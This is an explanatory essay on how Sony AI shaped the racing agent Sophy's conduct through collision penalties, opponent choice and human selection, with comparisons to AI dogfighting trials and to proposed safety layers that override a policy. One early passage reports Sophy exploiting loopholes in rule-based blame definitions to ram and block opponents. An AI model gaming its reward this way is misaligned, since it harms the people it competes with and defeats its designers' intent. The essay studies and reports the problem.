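Racing rules allow some accidental contact, and referees called stewards judge who was at fault. The game's data showed Sophy's developers when two cars touched but not who was to blame. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team began by penalising every contact, and Sophy sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when they approached. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the car pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and drove on alone.

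Penalising only the collisions Sophy caused seemed fairer. The team had too few labelled collisions to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, and Sophy learned to hit opponents in ways the rules didn't cover. Just over a week before its first public event, Sophy was pushing cars out of the way and blocking so aggressively that test drivers said it would be thrown out.

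The solution was to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for contact that was probably Sophy's fault. For hitting a car from behind, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i c_i\, f_i\, \lVert v - v_i \rVert^2$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if Sophy is touching car $i$ and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is 1 if that car is in front, and $v$ and $v_i$ are the two velocities. Doubling the difference in speed makes the penalty four times as large. On the fastest track, the team also penalised sideswipes on straights and most collisions in corners. The small penalty applied whoever was at fault, so Sophy couldn't avoid it by exploiting the definition of blame.

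### Opponents also determine how cautious a policy is

The expected penalty for driving near another car is roughly the penalty for contact multiplied by the chance of contact. Engineers set the contact penalty directly, but the policy learns the chance of contact from its training opponents.

Wurman and colleagues found that ordinary self-play gave Sophy a poor estimate of that chance. A person may brake for a corner slightly earlier than Sophy or its copies would, so a policy trained only against copies can run into the back of a human driver and be penalized. Wurman and colleagues contrast this with zero-sum games such as chess, where a player isn't penalized for an opponent's mistake.

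Sophy's developers trained it against a mixture of earlier policies and the game's slower built-in drivers. They also set up situations that rarely arise by chance, such as following an opponent that always keeps to one side of a straight. To measure the effect of the mixture, they trained five policies against each of three groups of opponents, then raced teams of four against the October 2021 version of Sophy.

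Policies trained only against the built-in drivers caused many more questionable collisions. Policies trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and scored poorly. Training against the mixture produced the best results on both measures. A league with enough reckless opponents to make avoidance the best response could therefore make a policy worse at racing people.

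Opponent-blind policies probably made up only about 5 per cent of the opponents in the Zurich league training. That share may have been large enough to teach the drones caution but too small to make them give up places, although nobody has tested other proportions.

People also played a large part in choosing which version of Sophy would race. The team saved many policies during training, compared their speed and collisions, and watched videos of the most promising ones. Test drivers then raced the finalists and reported how they behaved. Sophy's conduct therefore came partly from human selection and not only from its reward function.

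### The two team races of 2021

Four copies of Sophy raced four leading Japanese players in July and again in October. Each event had three races, and the last, at the Circuit de la Sarthe, counted double.

| Event | Sophy's points | Human points | Recorded collision penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 70 | 86 | Sophy 2, humans 1 (whole event) |
| October | 104 | 52 | Sophy 2, humans 1 (Sarthe only) |

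Sophy led by 40 points to 38 before the last race in July. It had qualified for that race nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans, but it couldn't catch the two leaders until the last lap. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains that Sophy slowed down unnecessarily whenever another car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation it had rarely met in training.

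One copy of Sophy finally passed the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, but when he used its slipstream to attack again, it braked and let him through. Its training opponents had been too slow to pass it back, so it had little experience defending a position. Sophy had also been too cautious in the early tests, but this time the main cause was lack of experience, so a smaller collision penalty might not have fixed it.

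For the October rematch, the team trained Sophy against stronger opponents and added a test that rejected policies that braked in situations like Yamanaka's pass. In the rematch, Sophy overtook Yamanaka in almost the same place and held its line when the cars came nearly wheel to wheel.

Sophy received two collision penalties at Sarthe in October, at least as many as in the whole July event, so cleaner driving doesn't explain its better result. The counts are too small to show a trend, but they suggest that the team made Sophy more competitive without making it noticeably safer for its opponents.

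The start at Sarthe was especially difficult. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first corners fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when people were in the race. In October, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres, chosen because test drivers found its behaviour acceptable, and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The Sophy that started first still collided with a human driver in the first corners and fell to last place before recovering to win.

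In an unofficial rematch right afterwards, the team used the starting policy for the whole race and got similar results. This more acceptable policy may therefore have hurt the team's results very little, although one race can't rule out a loss of several places.

### Later versions and public play

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a camera view in place of Sophy's exact information about other cars. The agent started last against 19 built-in drivers and usually won. At Sarthe, it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did, although the team had excluded policies with more contact time than he had in his worst race. A version of Sophy with exact information had less contact. The champion had only three attempts per track, and neither he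 nor the machines faced human opponents in these tests.

Under the coefficients that Lee and colleagues publish, a car can recover the penalty for brief contact by gaining ground. Each command during contact loses a fixed 6 points, plus an amount that grows with the difference in speed. Gaining a metre on a nearby rival earns 3 points, so a car that leans on a rival at equal speed for a tenth of a second recovers the fixed penalty by gaining two metres. Longer contact incurs a much larger penalty.

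Another approach replaces the hand-written penalties with a description in words. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions from such a description, and a model that can interpret video choose between the resulting drivers. One researcher then commented on the best driver in each round. The method produced agents competitive with Sophy, but it leaves the video model and the researcher to decide what counts as fair driving, and they may disagree with a steward.

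Ordinary players first raced Sophy in February 2023, on four circuits of Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* describes making it stable enough to race players of every level. The number of cars it could drive rose from four to over 300 during 2023. Sony AI (2025) then added version 2.1 to the game's custom races, and PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* (2025) announced version 3.0 as part of a paid add-on.

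Races against ordinary players would be a good test of Sophy's conduct, but Sony doesn't appear to have published how often Sophy touched the players' cars or who was at fault. The releases show that Sony considered the policy good enough to sell, which is weaker evidence than a collision rate would be.

### Rules enforced from outside

A steward's penalty in Gran Turismo forces a car to slow to 100 kilometres per hour in certain parts of the track. The car loses time for bad driving, but the penalty can't change a policy that has stopped learning. Engineers have to include a similar penalty in training or reject policies that drive in ways that would be penalised.

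Sophy took unnecessary risks by trying to overtake cars at once even when they would soon have to serve a penalty. A human driver who knows about the penalty can wait and pass the car easily.

Air combat training has much stricter rules because a collision can kill both pilots. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest. A learned policy from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because of the collision risk. The score therefore partly reflects different limits on risk, since the simulation allowed a tactic that pilots are trained not to use.

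In September 2023, learned policies flew an experimental F-16, the X-62A, in real dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the policy off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it shows only that nothing alarmed the pilots enough for them to intervene. A record of the smallest separation in each fight would show how much room the policy left.

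Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a learned agent in a Gripen E fighter in 2025, also with a pilot aboard. The flights covered combat beyond visual range, so the aircraft were too far apart to test whether the agent keeps clear of an opponent.

### A layer that can overrule the policy

A separate program could do the job of a safety pilot, who can't notice danger and react in time when two drones are centimetres apart. The program would check every command, let safe ones through and replace any that would leave no certain way to avoid a collision.

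Let $s(t)$ be the distance between the two machines at time $t$. From the current state $x$, the layer calculates the smallest distance it can guarantee:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{own response}}\ \min_{\text{opponent's moves}}\ \min_{t}\ s(t)$$

If the policy's next command would bring $V$ below the collision distance, the layer takes over and flies the response that keeps the machines furthest apart. As long as $V$ starts above that distance and the model is accurate, no opponent can force a collision.

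The equilibrium guarantee applies because the layer treats the opponent as if it were trying to crash, which makes the game zero-sum. The guarantee therefore covers a reckless, distracted or hostile person, provided that person's machine is no more manoeuvrable than the one in the model.

The assumption about the opponent determines how much room the layer needs. Suppose two drones approach each other in a straight line at a relative speed $c$. One can accelerate away at $a$, and the other can accelerate towards it at $b$. The first drone avoids contact if the gap between them is at least

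$$\frac{c^2}{2(a-b)}.$$

The drones that Geles and colleagues flew can accelerate sideways at about 63 metres per second squared while holding their height. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, ignoring delays and the time needed to tilt, the gap would have to be:

| Opponent's assumed acceleration towards the drone | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 m |
| Half the drone's own | 0.4 m |
| 90 per cent of the drone's own | 2.0 m |
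| Equal to the drone's own | No gap is enough |

In this simple model, identical drones can't have a worst-case guarantee once they are closing on each other. A usable safety layer therefore has to assume that people won't always make the worst possible move. But a layer that assumes they will fly straight fails when they swerve, so it still has to predict what a person will do. A gap of 2 metres would also be impractical on a track where the drones start 1 metre apart and the gates are 1.5 metres wide.

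Keeping a safe distance need not slow a drone that is alone or well ahead, but it can when the drone catches a slower opponent. If the safety layer stopped a drone with a best lap of 5.10 seconds from passing a pilot who was 5 per cent slower, the drone would lose just over a quarter of a second per lap. This could easily decide a close race, even if the layer never issued a drastic command.

A layer also needs a fallback that can fly the machine from whatever state the policy leaves it in. A failure in Sophy shows why, although its handover wasn't a safety measure. In July 2021, Sophy used one policy when driving alone and another in traffic. One copy switched policies in the middle of a corner and spun off because the traffic policy couldn't handle the car's speed. The team then trained a single policy for both situations.

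*Robust Stackelberg-Supervised Overtaking Policy with Persistent Tactical Corridors for Autonomous Racing* describes a related problem with policies that output commands directly. They leave little freedom to find another safe plan as an overtaking move develops. A supervising program can replace the command, but it has no information about whether the command was part of a pass on the left, a pass on the right or a move to drop back.

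Safety layers work in some real aircraft. Many US F-16s carry a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, and it has saved several pilots' lives. It acts at the last moment so that it rarely interferes with normal flying. But the ground doesn't move, so this success is little evidence that a safety layer would work when it has to allow for a human opponent. None of the learned racing policies discussed here appears to have used such a layer against people.

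### Do people take advantage of a machine that yields?

A machine that always gives way may stop being safe once people learn that it does. Sony AI worried that opponents would exploit Sophy's early caution, but didn't measure whether they did. Yamanaka's pass in July 2021 shows that a human can gain a place when a machine brakes, but not that he expected it to brake. A single pass also can't show that people drive differently once they expect the machine to brake.

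Knowing what the machine will do matters because cutting in front of it is dangerous if it doesn't yield. Suppose a driver gains $G$ if the machine gives way and loses $L$ in a crash, and the machine gives way with probability $y$. Cutting in pays if

$$yG > (1-y)L, \quad \text{or} \quad y > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a crash would harm a driver ten times as much as cutting in would benefit them, cutting in front of a machine is worthwhile only if the machine yields more than 91 per cent of the time. A machine that yields 80 per cent of the time removes that incentive, but it hits people who misjudge it. Geles and colleagues want machines to be both predictable and conservative around people, but that combination makes cutting in worthwhile.

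The closest measurements come from economic games. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they were less willing to cooperate in return and more willing to exploit it. This supports the worry that people feel freer to take advantage of a machine. But nobody in those games could be hurt or lose a drone, and fear of a crash may restrain a driver who would exploit a program for money.
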